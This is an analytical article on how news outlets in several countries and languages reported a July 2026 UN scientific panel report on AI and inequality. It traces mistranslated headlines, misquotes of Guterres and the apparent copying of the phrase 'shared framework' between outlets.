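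The word "shared" may have come from the press release, which refers to shared understanding, shared evidence, a shared scientific language and, twice, a shared scientific foundation. All five uses of the word concern knowledge rather than rules.

The Guardian also overstated the share of people without internet access. It reported that more than 2 billion people, "almost a third" of the world's population, are offline, and credited the figure to ITU. The Panel and ITU both put the share at about a quarter, and a third would be about 2.7 billion people. The older data that Microsoft used imply 32%, so The Guardian may have combined a newer count with an older percentage.

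The Irish Examiner's headline attributes the warning to the "UN", although The Guardian's text mostly refers to the report or the Panel. Using "UN" this way is common but misleading, because the experts write independently of UN officials and member governments. The story doesn't quote any of the experts by name, and it appeared too early to include UN Secretary-General António Guterres's remarks at the launch.

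### One Euronews story in many languages

Euronews, a European broadcaster, published one story by Pascale Davies on 2 July, with versions in twelve other languages. The English version, *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026), credits the warning to "UN experts", which is more accurate than "UN". Its summary narrows the Panel's warning about gaps "across firms, regions and countries" to the gap between rich and poor countries.

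Each version has a main headline, and some have a second one that appears when people share the link. The second French headline is the title of Euronews' *La marge pour réguler l'IA se réduit, l'ONU alerte sur les inégalités* (2026). The second Spanish and Portuguese headlines are in Euronews' *El margen para controlar la IA se reduce* (2026) and Euronews' *ONU alerta* (2026). The table translates some of the headlines. The German and Turkish wordings come from those versions' web addresses.

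| Version | Headline in English | How firm it is about inequality |
|---|---|---|
| English, main | Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality | Possible |
| English, second | Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality | Unclear |
| French, main | Time to regulate AI is shrinking and could widen inequalities | Possible |
| German | Time to control AI is running out, inequality looms | A threat |
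| Portuguese, second | Window to control AI is closing, inequality is growing | A fact |
| Turkish | Chance to control AI has been missed, inequality may increase | Possible |
| Arabic, main | Chance to control AI is dwindling, with a risk of greater inequality | A risk |

The second Portuguese headline is wrong, because the Panel did not report that AI is already increasing inequality between countries. The Turkish wording is also wrong, because the Panel thinks governments still have time to act. Ressa told reporters that "the window to act is open".

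The word "closing" is easier to defend, because Ressa also warned that the window may already have closed by the time the evidence is conclusive. The Next Web used the same metaphor in its headline a day before Euronews did, and reported that the Panel thought the chance to write common rules might not last long.

Translation also introduced a subtler change. Most English readers will take "it" in "it could widen inequality" to mean AI. The main French, Spanish and Portuguese headlines have no such pronoun, so grammatically the shrinking time or the closing window is what could make inequality worse. Readers may conclude that inequality will grow if governments act too late, whereas the Panel warned about what AI itself may do.

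The Arabic version appeared two minutes after the English one, under the same byline, so it is a translated European story rather than Arab coverage. Its summary is slightly stronger than the English one, adding that AI may deepen global inequality as well as widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

### Okaz and The National

Okaz published its story in its politics section, with a Cairo byline, three hours before Euronews published its own. The headline translates as "UN report warns: AI may deepen the inequality gap between the world's countries". It keeps the "may" and is the clearest of the six stories' main headlines about which kind of inequality it means.

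The first sentence is less accurate. According to Okaz, the report warned that the gap may widen unless countries agree on a shared international framework for developing and using AI responsibly. The Panel's condition was complementary investment, and it mainly concerned workers and owners of capital. A minister who read only Okaz might therefore try to negotiate a treaty, when reading the Panel's report might have led them to spend more on training nurses and digitising their records.

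Other journalists added their own conditions. IPS, a news agency that concentrates on developing countries, reported in *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) that countries "will be left at a greater disadvantage" without scientific evidence to guide their policies. The UN's own news service added a condition about closing gaps in computing, skills and data, which is much closer to the Panel's argument.

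Okaz's condition resembles a warning Guterres gave two weeks later. On 17 July he said in Shanghai that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). But he had not made that connection when Okaz published its story. He did not mention inequality in his remarks at the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He argued that without shared rules, governments and people will have less say in how AI turns out.

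Okaz reported that argument correctly in its second paragraph but was less accurate with another of his lines, "The science is here." Guterres meant that governments now have the evidence they need, but Okaz quotes him as saying that scientific developments have become a reality nobody can ignore. Okaz also introduces Guterres before the Panel, so readers could easily mistake the shared framework in the first paragraph and the shared rules in the second for a single UN proposal.

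The rest of the Okaz story corrects some of that impression. It reports that Panel members faced criticism at the press conference for not making binding recommendations or calling for an international body to review advanced models. Nobody had asked for *binding* recommendations, but the story summarises the members' reply well. This passage is hard to reconcile with the first sentence, since a Panel that refuses to recommend policy is unlikely to have made its warning depend on a policy.

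Gabriel Elizondo of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera English asked the question about an international body, according to the UN's automatic transcript. His question so influenced the story in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, though Okaz described it only as criticism.

By contrast, The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, did not mention inequality in the headline or summary of its report, Massoud (2026), *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*. The report came from the newspaper's US bureau about four hours after the launch. Its summary says that Guterres considers shared AI rules essential, which is a fair account of his remarks.

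Neither newspaper's headline has a regional angle. Gulf governments are investing heavily in AI, and people in the United Arab Emirates use it more than people in almost any other country, so the story could have been about whether the Gulf will be on the rich side of the gap. Judging by the headlines, neither newspaper thought that was the main news.

Both countries' newspapers had already covered inequality between countries in December 2025, when UNDP published its own report on the subject. Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) quoted UNDP's view that AI "is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries". Okaz wrote more cautiously that the world *may* see such an era. Anyone searching for "UN report" and "AI inequality" could easily confuse UNDP's report with the Panel's, but inequality between countries was UNDP's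 main subject and one of many for the Panel.

### How "shared framework" spread

A Pakistani newspaper provides the clearest evidence of copying. The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) appeared three hours after the Irish Examiner's version and before the launch. Its first sentence makes the same three points as The Guardian's in the same order: AI may worsen global inequality, the Panel proposed a shared framework, and adoption and investment are growing unevenly. Most of the changes are synonyms, such as "aggravate" for "exacerbate". The newspaper wrote that the Panel "reportedly" gave the warning, which suggests it was relying on someone else's story. It also misspelled Bengio's name.

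UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, probably drew on The Guardian too, directly or through another outlet. Its headline translates as "UN warns that AI may increase global inequality", and its summary mentions a shared framework for responsible development without naming who proposed it. UNN attributes the inequality to uneven access to AI and omits the Panel's main point that equal access would not be enough.

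Okaz's source is harder to trace. Its story has too much in common with one on the English-language site of GMX, a German email provider, to be a combination of The Guardian's story and Okaz's own notes on the press conference. Both stories make the widening of inequality conditional, and in GMX's *UN warns that rapid AI development could worsen global inequality* (2026) the condition is that governments fail to establish shared rules. Both then turn to Guterres, describe the Panel and the uses of AI, explain why access is not enough, and quote or paraphrase Ressa. The Guardian's story, as the Irish Examiner carried it, follows a different order and does not include Ressa.

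Okaz and GMX also match in smaller details. Both add disinformation to The Guardian's examples of misuse, which were fraud and influencing elections. Both put Guterres's appeal not to wait next to his line about the science being here, although he said them several paragraphs apart. Two journalists could have made one of these choices independently, but probably not all of them.

GMX cannot be Okaz's only source, because GMX leaves out the criticism at the press conference. More likely, both drew on a source that included Guterres, Ressa and the reporters' questions. That source might be a version of The Guardian's story updated after the launch, or another agency's rewrite of the story. Its writer may have created the condition by combining The Guardian's shared framework with Guterres's warning about AI advancing without shared rules.

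GMX misquoted Guterres by running two of his sentences together. He said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and began his next sentence with "What we do with it". GMX quoted him as saying "We can no longer say we did not know what we do", which changed a statement about evidence into an admission about people's own actions.

| Story or speech | Time (GMT) | Phrase | Whose idea it appears to be |
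|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, in the Irish Examiner | 1 July, 10:16 | "shared framework" | The Panel's |
| The News International | 1 July, 13:17 | "shared framework" | The Panel's |
| Guterres at the launch | 1 July, from 15:00 | "shared rules" | Guterres's |
| Massoud, in The National | 1 July, 19:22 | "shared AI rules" | Guterres's |
| Okaz | 2 July, 07:21 | "shared international framework" | The UN report's |
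| GMX | After the launch | "shared rules" | The UN's |
| UNN | Unclear | "shared framework" | The UN report's |

The phrase may therefore have had two origins. The Guardian used "shared framework" before Guterres spoke in public, so it cannot have taken the phrase from his speech. The National kept his "shared rules" separate from the Panel's findings. Okaz and GMX merged the two ideas and linked them to inequality, which neither the Panel nor Guterres had done.

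A month later, on 4 August, CyberPeace's *AI and the New Global Divide*, a blog post from an Indian non-profit, still presented frameworks against inequality as the report's main lesson. It also claimed that the United States has about 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The Panel's figure is the share of computing power in the largest known AI clusters. A country with bigger machines could have that share with far fewer than 75% of the machines.

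### Outlets that led on something else

*UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), written for the American technology site Engadget three hours before the launch, led with the pace of AI. The summary quotes the Panel's view that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad" and calls for better safeguards.

Reporters at the launch were more interested in inequality than many of the headlines suggest. Four of the ten who asked questions, from the Italian agency ANSA, IPS, the Economic Times of India and Reuters, raised differences between countries. ANSA's reporter asked how the Panel would stop its warning from becoming "another unenforced framework", which suggests that some journalists already expected some kind of framework. But of the two reporters from Middle Eastern broadcasters, one, from Al Jazeera English, asked about reviewing new models, and the other, from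 Rudaw, a Kurdish network based in Iraq, asked about the future of journalism.

The Reuters reporter was surprised that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had not expressed more concern about the AI gap. Yet the Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, opens with AI's benefits and risks, then lists nine details from the report. Uneven adoption is fourth and the concentration of computing power is fifth. The story does not contain the word "inequality" or Bengio's statement that the gap between the haves and the have-nots is likely to grow if AI keeps improving exponentially. GMX also left out that statement, although it was the strongest thing either co-chair said about inequality that day.

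Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) closely follows the UN's press release. The Chinese state agency quoted Bengio, Ressa and Guterres from the release but not Gill, and so left out its only mention of inequality. It also replaced the words "to societies, to security, and to our species" with an ellipsis in Ressa's statement that the risks are too high.
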